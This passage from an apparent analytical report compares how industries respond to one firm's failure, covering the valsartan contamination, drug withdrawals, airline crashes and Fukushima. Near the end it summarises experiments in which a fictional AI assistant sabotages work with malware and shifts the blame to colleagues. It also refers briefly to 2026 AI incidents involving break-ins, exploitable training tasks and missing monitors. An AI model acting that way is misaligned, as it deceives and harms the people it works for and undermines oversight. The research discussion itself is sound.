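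Other evidence suggests that many NSAIDs do raise cardiovascular risk. European regulators concluded in 2006 that they could not rule out a small increase in risk for the class, especially with high doses and long use, according to EMA's *Assessment report for Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAIDs) and cardiovascular risk* (2012). In 2013 a large international group pooled hundreds of trials and found that COX-2 drugs and high-dose diclofenac raised the rate of major heart attacks and strokes by about a third compared with a placebo, while high-dose naproxen did not appear to. The FDA put the question to another committee in 2014 and strengthened the warnings on NSAIDs in 2015. Its 2005 assumption of a broad class effect was therefore roughly right, though the risk varies with the drug and the dose.

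In 2018 an FDA panel concluded from the PRECISION trial that Celebrex was no riskier for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen, according to Michigan Public (2018). Nissen and colleagues had warned against extending their result to the more than two dozen other NSAIDs on the market, each of which may have its own risks.

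## Contaminated valsartan: from one factory to a check of every manufacturer

Baycol and Vioxx were dangerous in themselves, but the danger in valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, came from a contaminant, so regulators had to find out which factories might be producing it. In June 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai reported a probable carcinogen in its valsartan, and the first recalls concerned only that supplier. Fifteen months later, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators told every company selling a medicine with a chemically synthesised ingredient to check for similar contaminants. The checks showed that the industry had several separate problems rather than a single shared one.

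### How the carcinogen formed

The contaminant was NDMA (N-nitrosodimethylamine), one of a family of chemicals called nitrosamines. It causes cancer in laboratory animals, and people also take in traces of it from food, water and air. Nitrosamines can form when a nitrite, a kind of salt best known for curing meat, meets a nitrogen compound called an amine, usually in acid. According to EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), a factory making valsartan could bring the two together by accident:

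1. The factory uses an azide, a highly reactive nitrogen compound, to build a ring of nitrogen and carbon atoms into the molecule.
2. Some azide is left over. It can damage DNA, so the factory destroys it with sodium nitrite and acid.
3. Some of the solvent, dimethylformamide, breaks down into an amine.
4. The nitrite reacts with the amine and produces NDMA.

A step meant to remove one dangerous substance therefore created another. Zhejiang Huahai had introduced the solvent in a process change it approved in November 2011 to raise yield and cut costs.

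Routine purity tests were unlikely to reveal the NDMA. Manufacturers test for the impurities they expect from their process, and the usual limit for an unexpected one is 0.10%, or 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Zhejiang Huahai's worst batch contained 240 ppm of NDMA. EMA later set the limit for NDMA in valsartan at 0.3 ppm, so a batch could contain 800 times that limit and still pass a general purity test.

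### The case against Zhejiang Huahai

The company had nevertheless missed some clues. To check for leftover solvents, a laboratory separates a sample into its components, each of which appears as a peak on a chart. On 6 June 2018 a customer complained of an unknown peak in Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. According to FDA's warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), the company told FDA inspectors who visited the factory that summer that it had seen a peak in the same region of its own charts and dismissed it as noise. Charts from 2012, when the company was validating the new process, also had at least one unidentified peak there.

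The company's investigation was also too narrow. Zhejiang Huahai blamed only the process that used the new solvent, but the FDA found NDMA in batches made by a different process without that solvent. The company had not considered whether blended batches, reused solvents or shared production lines could have spread the contamination.

Zhejiang Huahai replied that predicting NDMA would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice", and that other firms had also found it in their valsartan. The FDA answered that common practice can fall short of the legal standard, and that Zhejiang Huahai's NDMA levels were significantly higher than the other firms'.

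The company's defence of its 2011 decision has some force. In EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*, regulators acknowledged that nobody had recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in this group of drugs. According to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, the FDA's warning letter contradicted an earlier statement by the agency's leaders about whether the company should have realised that its valsartan was contaminated. The defence is much weaker on the unexplained peaks, since the company could have investigated those without knowing how NDMA forms.

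Inspectors had missed the contamination too. The FDA had recorded quality defects at the company in November 2016 and May 2017 (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*). By then patients had been taking the contaminated drug for more than four years.

### From one supplier to every medicine

EMA learned of the NDMA on 25 June 2018, and that summer national regulators recalled medicines made with Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan, mainly from pharmacies. According to O'Donnell (2019), in *Incident Management*, a major part of the early response was finding out whether other manufacturers' valsartan, or related drugs, could contain the same impurity.

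| Date | What happened | Medicines affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | The European Commission starts a formal review | All valsartan |
| August 2018 | Regulators learn of a second nitrosamine, NDEA | Valsartan and losartan |
| September 2018 | EMA widens the review | Five "sartans", blood-pressure drugs with the same ring |
| December 2018 | Regulators ask companies to test each batch of the ingredient before using it | Sartans |
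| April 2019 | Companies get two years to correct their processes | Sartans |
| April 2019 | Regulators ask companies to check for NDMA after a find at one Indian maker | Pioglitazone, a diabetes drug |
| September 2019 | EMA starts a review after reports of NDMA | Ranitidine, a heartburn drug |
| September 2019 | Regulators tell companies to review their products | All medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients |
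| May 2020 | The FDA asks five companies for recalls | Some slow-release metformin, another diabetes drug |
| June 2020 | EMA extends the general review | Biological medicines, such as those made from living cells |

The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines, which certifies drug ingredients, reviewed the production chemistry that manufacturers had filed with it. By the end of January 2019 it had suspended valsartan certificates held by seven companies in China, India and Mexico. Three of the seven had also lost certificates for losartan or irbesartan. Recalls of those two drugs eventually involved at least ten manufacturers, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021).

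The companies' assurances were poor evidence. Of 34 companies that answered EMA's questions about their valsartan medicines, only 11 supplied measurements of NDMA in the finished product. Some ingredient makers said their process could not form nitrosamines because it used no nitrite, but few supported this with test results. No irbesartan maker mentioned that reused solvents might have introduced nitrosamines.

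### Different causes of the same contamination

Reused solvents turned out to be a separate cause. If a factory treats solvent with nitrite and then recovers it for reuse, the solvent can carry nitrosamines into a product whose own production route cannot form them. Regulators had generally not assessed this risk because manufacturers did not include solvent recovery in the process they described in their applications. A search limited to companies that used Zhejiang Huahai's chemistry would have missed these cases.

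Such a search would also have found companies whose products were clean. More than half of the companies selling candesartan, another sartan, confirmed that their process included steps that might generate nitrosamines, yet none reported NDMA or NDEA above the limits. EMA attributes this to manufacturers often building the ring early, so that later purification steps can remove the contaminants. Many manufacturers used the hazardous reaction, but whether it contaminated the drug depended on the rest of each process.

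Ranitidine, best known as Zantac, had a different fault. Regulators suspected that the molecule itself breaks down over time and releases NDMA, and that more might form in the body. A small FDA trial published in 2021 found no sign that NDMA forms in the body. If the molecule does break down over time, tablets made in a clean factory could still become contaminated on the shelf. The EU suspended sales of all ranitidine medicines in 2020.

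NDMA formed in some finished metformin products. According to EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), the origin of the NDMA took some time to understand. Most metformin stayed on sale.

The general review then drew attention to a much more widespread problem. Many drugs are themselves amines, and traces of nitrite in a tablet's other ingredients can convert a little of the drug into a nitrosamine. EMA cites an estimate that about 40% of medicines on the market may be at risk, based on their structure. Companies have to change the other ingredients, the packaging or the storage conditions. Purifying the drug cannot solve the problem, because the vulnerable part is essential to the drug and the reaction happens in the finished product. But many of these newer nitrosamines are probably much less potent than NDMA, so the 40% is not an estimate of how many medicines are dangerous.

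According to *Nitrosamine Impurities In Medicines* (Unger, 2020), European regulators' June 2020 "lessons learnt" report on the contaminated sartans identified the main causes as manufacturers' insufficient knowledge of how the ingredient had been developed and poor design of the production process. Inspectors had also not routinely examined development studies. The companies selling the medicines usually buy the ingredient from someone else and may not have enough oversight of how it is made, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *Tackling Serious Impurities* (2020). The regulators' 40 recommendations therefore dealt mostly with supervision and the control of impurities in general. Banning one solvent would have prevented a repeat of the contamination at Zhejiang Huahai, but not the contamination of ranitidine.

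### How large the cancer risk was

EMA estimated the risk from experiments on rats. A daily dose of 0.096 milligrams of NDMA per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in about half of them. EMA assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so it divided this dose by 50,000 to find the dose that would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people. For a person weighing 50 kg, that is 96 nanograms a day, or about 2,450 micrograms over 70 years.

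In EMA's realistic worst case, a patient took 24.1 micrograms of NDMA a day for six years. The total, about 52,800 micrograms, is 21.5 times the lifetime allowance, so the extra risk of cancer is 21.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,000. Some patients may also have taken NDEA for four years, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 3,400. By comparison, about half of Europeans develop cancer at some point.

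Assuming that risk is proportional to dose probably overstates the risk at very low doses. EMA's outside experts preferred a second method, which gave a risk from NDMA of 10 to 14 in 100,000.

Studies of patients could hardly confirm such figures. A Danish study of 5,150 people found a cancer rate 1.09 times as high among those exposed, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.41, after an average of 4.6 years. Even if all 5,150 had taken the most contaminated tablets for six years, EMA's estimate implies about one extra cancer over all their lifetimes. Much larger studies from Germany in 2021 and France in 2022 also found no increase in cancer overall. Both found more liver cancer, by 16% and 12% respectively, among people who had taken contaminated valsartan. Increases that small could come from other differences between the groups, but they deserve some attention because NDMA mainly affects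 the liver in rats.

EMA decided against screening the patients for cancer because nobody knew which organ to examine and the tests carry risks of their own. A colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 4 people in 10,000 and causes major bleeding in about 8, while the worst-case estimate for the contaminated tablets was 3 extra cancers in 10,000.

### Whether the response was proportionate

Regulators told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had spoken to a doctor, because stopping was more dangerous than the NDMA. The recalls still did some harm, including critical shortages of sartans in Europe. In Ontario, Canada, the rate of valsartan users going to an emergency department with high blood pressure rose from about 11 to 17 per 10,000 in the month after the recall. These visits are far less serious than cancer, but the increase was measured, whereas the estimate of cancers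 was extrapolated from rats.

The general review caused much less disruption. Regulators could allow higher limits for up to three years while a company corrected its product, and EMA reports that critical shortages were exceptional. Companies bore most of the cost, since they had to assess every product and run very sensitive tests on those at risk. Supervising suppliers more closely also costs money. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines complained that some ingredient manufacturers restrict audits or charge for them, in one example £5,000 just to enter a site.

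The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based companies, supported most of the recommendations but denied that the international guideline on DNA-damaging impurities had failed. It blamed "a manufacturer not being aware of the risk" and argued that the guideline would have prevented the contamination if properly applied. That is a reasonable defence of the guideline's principles, but the guideline did not exist when Zhejiang Huahai changed its process in 2011, and a single unaware manufacturer cannot explain why seven companies lost certificates.

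Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic drugs, warned of an "overkill approach" and objected to strict limits on older products, which it regarded as "qualified by use". Valsartan is a good reason to doubt this argument. Patients took the contaminated drug for six years without anyone noticing, and, as with the older painkillers, long use could not have revealed a small increase in a common disease.

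EMA's safety advisers were divided. Some thought it was enough to keep nitrosamines below a calculated limit, while others wanted manufacturers to avoid any process that could form them, because the exposure was avoidable. EMA initially leaned towards the stricter view and planned to cut the NDMA limit for all sartans to 0.03 ppm after two years. That was a tenth of the health-based limit for valsartan and a hundredth of the limit for candesartan. In November 2020 it instead applied the same approach to sartans as to other medicines, with limits meant to keep the extra lifetime risk of cancer to 1 in 100,000.

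The wider search supports the regulators on chemically synthesised drugs, because companies found nitrosamines that nobody had been looking for. The critics had a stronger case on biological medicines, where the risk proved to be low.

### How regulators compelled the search

Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, but medicine companies had to check their products. Every American polio vaccine producer likewise had to meet the stricter rules after the Cutter incident. In the EU, a company needs a licence for each medicine and is legally responsible for its quality, even if another company makes the active ingredient. EMA and national regulators could therefore give the same instructions to every licence holder, including those nobody suspected, and could change or suspend a licence if a product failed.

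This power also let regulators reach foreign factories through the licence holders. European inspectors visited ingredient makers outside Europe only if they had a specific reason or a member state asked them to. Regulators had no central database linking ingredient makers to medicines, and some licence holders could not readily tell which of their batches contained a given supplier's ingredient. Once a licence holder had to account for the ingredient, it had to get the information from its supplier.

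The companies had to work in three steps, each with a deadline:

1. Assess whether nitrosamines could be present in each product.
2. Test the products at risk.
3. Change the process or product if the tests found nitrosamines, and apply for any necessary change to the licence.

A common testing standard made the companies' results comparable. In September 2018, official laboratories in Ireland, France and Germany published three methods for measuring NDMA in sartans, and EMA later asked companies to use one of them. If companies had chosen their own tests, one with an insensitive test could have truthfully reported finding no NDMA. Published limits then determined which results required action.

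Testing was still the slowest part because laboratories needed specialised equipment and had to adapt their methods to each drug. Regulators therefore moved the final deadline for chemically synthesised medicines from September 2022 to October 2023. Newly discovered nitrosamines also had no agreed limit until July 2023, when regulators adopted a scheme that assigns each one a limit between 18 and 1,500 nanograms a day based on its chemical structure.

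Regulators also did their own checks. Official laboratories had been testing medicines since the first reports about sartans, and inspectors checked some companies' assessments on site. In 2023 EMA and the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines began routinely measuring nitrosamines in samples of medicines licensed across the EU and comparing the results with the companies' own.

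## Studies of whether one firm's failure counts against the others

The aviation and medical cases ended so differently that almost anyone can find one to support their view of AI. Studies covering many accidents and drug withdrawals are a useful check against picking cases this way. Rivals gained from another firm's failure in some studies and lost in others.

Much of this research consists of event studies. Researchers estimate how a company's share price would normally have moved around the date of some news, given how the stock market moved. They attribute the rest of the movement, called the abnormal return, to the news, and average it over many events so that unrelated influences tend to cancel out.

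*Spillover* is harm to firms that had no part in the failure, for example when passengers become afraid to fly with any airline. *Switching* is customers moving from the firm that failed to its rivals. A rival that gains from switching has a strong reason to describe the fault as unique to the other firm, and little reason to check whether it has the same fault. A rival that suffers from spillover has a reason to want the fault corrected across the industry, but it may find it cheaper to persuade customers that it is different.

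### Airlines after a crash

*The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, summarises a study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003. Within one trading day, the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.8% and the aircraft manufacturer's by 0.8%. An earlier study, by Chance and Ferris in 1987, concluded that a crash hurt only the airline involved and not the rest of the industry.

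An average effect of zero on other airlines can hide two opposite effects, however. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated them by measuring how much each rival's market overlapped with that of the crashed airline. Passengers can switch only to an airline that flies where they want to go, so switching should help close competitors most. Fear of flying should hurt every airline. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line:

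abnormal return = a + b × overlap

Here b measures switching, and a, the expected return of a rival with no overlap, measures spillover. Suppose, for illustration, that a is −1% and b is 2%. A rival with 10% overlap loses 0.8%, while one with 80% overlap gains 0.6%. If overlap averages 50%, the average return is zero, and a study of average returns would miss both effects. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both switching and spillover.

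Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* that rival airlines' shares rise after crashes with few deaths and fall after crashes with many. The crashed airline's losses grow with the number of deaths.

That may be a sensible forecast of ticket sales, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether other airlines share the fault. Explosive vapour in a centre fuel tank killed 230 people on TWA Flight 800 but only one in Bangkok, where the aircraft was on the ground. If airlines judged their own risk by the death toll, they would have learned the least from Bangkok, even though it was the best evidence that the repairs made since Flight 800 were not enough.

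Investors' anxiety may also explain part of the fall in share prices after a large disaster. Kaplanski and Levy, whose work Akyildirim and colleagues also summarise, found that the whole stock market lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, although the economic loss was at most $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days. An event study subtracts the movement of the whole market, but some of the effect would remain if airline shares react more strongly than others to the same anxiety.

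Akyildirim and colleagues examined 610 aviation incidents between 1995 and 2019, in which 12,692 people died. In incidents up to 2009, the correlation between the affected company's shares and those of the wider aviation sector fell sharply. It looks as though investors singled out the affected company, although the paper calls this contagion. After 2010 the fall was less clear. Investors may have become less inclined to treat a crash as one airline's problem, but airlines and markets also changed in many other ways over those years.

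Nobody died in the door plug incident of 2024, and Boeing's rivals gained around that time, which fits the pattern for minor accidents. The AI break-ins of 2026 are not known to have killed anyone either. If customers and investors treat them like minor accidents, developers can expect to gain from their rivals' incidents, at least until a much worse one occurs.

### Patients after a drug withdrawal

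Unlike share prices, which show only what investors expected, prescription records show what customers did. The best-known studies are by the economists John Cawley and John Rizzo, who began with fen-phen, a popular combination of weight-loss drugs. Its manufacturer withdrew two of the ingredients, Pondimin and Redux, in September 1997 because they could fatally damage heart valves.

In the abstract of *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (2005), Cawley and Rizzo reported that after fen-phen was withdrawn, other drugs in the class gained users overall. In the revised text, which covers six classes of drug, they reported the opposite for slimming drugs. A year after the withdrawal, the odds that a person was taking one of the remaining drugs were a third lower. The result may have changed because the revised analysis adjusts for the general rise in prescriptions during those years.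 Cawley and Rizzo point out that without this adjustment, rivals would appear to gain more than they did.

The data come from a national survey with 124,314 yearly observations of adults from 1996 to 2002. The table compares the use of rival drugs in the year before each withdrawal with their use one year after it. The last column gives another possible explanation for the change.

| What the drug treated | Withdrawn drug | Its share of the class | Change in the odds of using a rival | Another possible explanation |
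|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Pondimin and Redux | 46.9% | −33% | Doctors had prescribed one rival together with them |
| Pain | Duract | 1.2% | −11% | Celebrex and Vioxx came on sale in 1999 |
| High blood pressure | Posicor | 0.3% | −4%, possibly chance | Use was already falling |
| Heartburn | Propulsid | 57.7% | +54% | Use may already have been rising |
| Irritable bowel | Lotronex | 8.1% | −32% | The fall had largely disappeared a year later |
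| High cholesterol | Baycol | 4.7% | +52% | Use was already rising |

In the published version, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), Cawley and Rizzo concluded that the evidence of harm to rivals was stronger than the evidence of gains. They discounted the gains for heartburn and cholesterol drugs because use of those drugs was already growing before the withdrawals. But the same objection applies to some of the losses. The odds of using a rival blood-pressure drug fell by more in the year before Posicor's withdrawal than in the three years after it. It also seems unlikely that the withdrawal of Duract, which had 1.2% of its market, frightened so many people away from ibuprofen and naproxen. More likely, many of them switched to Celebrex and Vioxx, which are not on Cawley and Rizzo's list of rivals.

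The obesity result is the largest and longest-lasting, but phentermine makes it harder to interpret. Phentermine was a substitute for the withdrawn drugs, and patients had also taken it with them as the other half of fen-phen. Its sales could therefore have fallen when those drugs were withdrawn, even if nobody thought phentermine was dangerous.

Cawley and Rizzo also explain that rivals should gain when the people who switch from the withdrawn drug outnumber those who stop taking a rival drug out of fear and those who decide not to start one, combined. Suppose 300,000 people take the withdrawn drug and 30% of them switch, giving rivals 90,000 patients. If 30,000 of the rivals' existing patients stop and 100,000 potential patients never start, rivals lose 40,000 overall. If 60% switch instead, they gain 50,000. Rivals are more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share,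 as happened with heartburn drugs, but rival slimming drugs lost patients.

After a drug is withdrawn, few of its users may switch to a competitor. In the survey, 18 of the 19 people who had taken Pondimin or Redux in 1997 took no slimming drug the next year, though about two-thirds of people on other slimming drugs also stopped from one year to the next. The Baycol figures are better evidence that fear made people stop. Of 37 people who took Baycol in 2001, 49% then gave up cholesterol drugs altogether, compared with an average of 15% among users of the other statins. The other statins were much safer than Baycol, so some of these patients probably gave up a treatment that would have protected them.

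### Why Celebrex gained and Bextra lost

Prescriptions after Vioxx's withdrawal show both spillover to one substitute and switching to others. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, analysed about 115 million prescriptions from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. After allowing for earlier trends, they found that prescriptions for Bextra fell by 52% in the first six months after the withdrawal, while those for Celebrex rose by 16%. Prescriptions also rose by 9% for older anti-inflammatory drugs and by 16% for painkillers of a different type.

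All three COX-2 drugs were open to the same suspicion, so guilt by association alone cannot explain why Celebrex gained while Bextra declined. Bextra had bad news of its own that winter, including a stronger warning about skin reactions. Celebrex's gain did not last, and its prescriptions fell by about 19% after the FDA acted against both drugs in April 2005.

Patients and doctors seem to have grouped the drugs largely by the label "COX-2" and regarded the older painkillers as the safe alternative. The FDA then warned that most of the older painkillers might carry a similar risk, so the 9% gain shows only that people believed they were different.

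The stock market evidence on medicines is just as mixed. According to Cawley and Rizzo's review, one study of withdrawals from 1974 to 1982 found that rivals' shares fell by about 1% in the two weeks around the news, while another, covering 1966 to 1998, found that they rose. Researchers disagree about what a third study, Dranove and Olsen's 1994 analysis of 18 events, showed. Collins and colleagues say it found no effect on rivals' sales but a fall in their share prices, while Cawley and Rizzo say it found no net effect on share prices.

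If Collins and colleagues are right, the likely explanation is regulation. Dranove and Olsen suggested that investors expected stricter rules for every manufacturer, which would reduce profits even if no patient changed drugs. A rival's shares can therefore fall because the whole industry will have to act, or because frightened customers have left, which may not require any firm to change. Neither share prices nor prescriptions show whether a rival changed its product or how it was made.

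### Whether airlines learn from accidents

Accident rates come closer to measuring change. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more of these in recent years later had slightly fewer per 100,000 departures. This may be partly due to chance, since an airline usually does better after a few unlucky years even if it learns nothing.

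Their more interesting finding is that the variety of causes mattered more than the number of accidents. They sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance, and calculated a score for each accident:

variety = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the proportion of an accident's causes in each category. An accident with only one cause scores 0. One with two mechanical causes and a pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They also calculated a combined score for all of an airline's recent accidents.

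A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of an airline's accidents was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, where the average was about 4. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of past events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer. The two factors are hard to separate completely because airlines that had more accidents usually had more varied ones too.

An executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety could help. At one airline, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and it crashed. Within a year, a mechanic at the same airline forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. If the airline had suffered only the first accident, it could have blamed the pilot. With both to explain, it noticed that pilots and mechanics were hurrying because the company emphasized leaving on time so heavily.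 Comparing AI incidents that look different, such as OpenAI's improvised message boards and Anthropic's attack through PyPI, could help for the same reason.

The benefit of variety applied mainly to specialists (airlines with few types of aircraft). Airlines with mixed fleets appeared to learn from other airlines' experience instead. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the miles all airlines had flown. That total rises as technology and regulation improve, so this finding is not good evidence that an airline learns from a competitor's crash.

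After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways, which also flew Concorde, had recommended a change to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had never made it.

In 2007 Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin reported that American freight railways learned from one another's accidents mostly when their own accident rates were far from their targets. Railways close to their targets relied more on their own experience. If AI developers behave the same way, a developer satisfied with its own safety record will learn the least from a rival's incident.

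Later studies of coal mines and rocket launches mostly found that organisations learn more from serious failures than from minor ones. Haunschild and Sullivan, however, found that airlines whose past accidents had been more severe had higher accident rates afterwards. Perhaps those airlines were already more dangerous. The lessons can also fade. In 2015 Haunschild and two colleagues described how drug companies become more cautious after a serious error and then gradually return their attention to new products.

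### How people generalise from one AI system

There is no long record of AI failures to analyse in this way, so researchers have relied on experiments. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked 720 Americans to read about an assistant at work, described to half as a chatbot and to half as a person. In one version the assistant follows normal procedure. In the other it deliberately installs malicious software to give itself an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues get the blame.

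Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to do various bad things. The misdeed raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between those two increases could have been due to chance.

The results diverged in a second experiment, with 684 people. This time the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". One bad AI raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while one bad person hardly changed the rating of humans, from 4.05 to 4.15.

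Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may be a reasonable way to treat new evidence. People have met thousands of others, so one dishonest human assistant adds almost nothing to what they know about humanity. Most know much less about AI systems, so one case may reasonably change their views more. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly.

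In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found a similar pattern for mistakes rather than misdeeds, in 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one study, participants read a news article in which either an algorithm or an official in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated how likely an algorithm or official in Kentucky was to make such errors. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the official.

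The gap seems to depend on how alike people think the systems are. In another study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different contractors trained the algorithms for different states, and that the algorithms therefore had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not reliably different from the rating for a person. Ignorance of technology does not seem to explain the gap. People who had studied or worked in computing showed a gap of about the same size, and so did people who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI.

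A rival developer makes much the same claim when it says its own models are different. The experiment suggests such a claim can persuade the public, although participants had no reason to doubt it and heard nobody dispute it. Longoni and colleagues regard the public's usual reaction as overgeneralising, because government algorithms probably differ a great deal. Leading AI models share much more of their training, so generalising from one to another is more reasonable.

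Neither set of experiments compared one AI developer with another. Manoli and colleagues did not name a company behind Ezal, so participants who blamed "AIs" could not blame a developer instead. Both teams also asked about invented or unfamiliar systems right after participants read about them. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may react differently to news about Claude.

### Why experts may generalise less than the public

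In these experiments the public readily blamed AI as a whole, yet many of the people who knew most about the 2026 incidents blamed something particular to one company or one test. Technical training alone cannot explain the difference, given how the computing specialists answered. But those specialists had read only a few sentences about a benefits algorithm, while an engineer who studies a real incident finds details such as an open network connection or a missing monitor. Each such detail makes the incident look more specific to that company or test. Developers also have a commercial interest in emphasising those details.

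The public's view also differs from the view that developers' shared training methods are at fault. Somebody who distrusts all AI may want fewer chatbots in schools or no data centre nearby, but neither change would remove exploitable tasks from training runs. Public anger can give politicians a reason to regulate every developer, but they still need experts to tell them which practice to change. If those experts think only one company is at fault, the new rules may leave the shared training methods unchanged.

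### An industry's shared reputation

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that when outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, the firms in an industry share a reputation, or "reputation commons", and each has too little reason to protect it. Suppose a precaution costs one firm $10 million and would prevent $30 million in lost sales across an industry of six equal firms. The firm's own share of the saving is only $5 million, so it does not take the precaution.

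Firms can respond by helping outsiders tell them apart, for example by publishing their safety records, or by improving together. The American chemical industry chose a joint programme, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies promised to follow common codes of practice, but for years they faced no real penalty for breaking them.

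King and Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Yet Barnett and King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company hurt the others' share prices less once the programme existed. Investors had apparently become less worried about the industry as a whole, although the members were not improving any faster. A joint safety programme for AI could produce the same result if outsiders cannot check what its members do.

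### How experts set Fukushima apart

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Nuclear experts had calculated that such accidents were extremely unlikely. In 2014 John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts assess dangerous technologies, described four arguments that let the nuclear experts stand by those calculations. People have used similar arguments about the AI incidents.

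| Argument | Fukushima | AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It was not really a failure | The tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had planned for | Google's view that Gemini acted appropriately |
| Other systems are different | The reactors were old and Japanese regulation was weak | The view of some OpenAI staff that the July test was too unusual to count |
| People broke the rules | The operator had disregarded warnings about tsunamis | Aviv Nahum's view that the incidents were preventable security mistakes |
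| The fault has been corrected | Plants have added barriers and backup power | OpenAI's new requirement to monitor such tests |

These arguments can be correct. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. That is strong evidence that Fukushima's operator made avoidable mistakes.

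Downer objects that experts can find something special about every accident. Suppose they had calculated one meltdown per 100,000 years of running a reactor. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, so the expected number of meltdowns was about 0.15. There had been at least five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Anyone who sets aside each of those accidents as unrepresentative is left with a count of zero, and the calculation looks sound. A particular mistake may explain one plant's meltdown, but a calculation of how often reactors melt down should already allow for human error.

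Some governments acted after the Fukushima accident before experts had revised their calculations. Germany closed eight reactors within months and decided to phase out the rest. The European Union had its members test how well all their nuclear plants would withstand extreme events. In March 2012 the US regulator ordered every American plant to prepare for losing power and cooling at all its reactors at once, including plants that no tsunami could reach.
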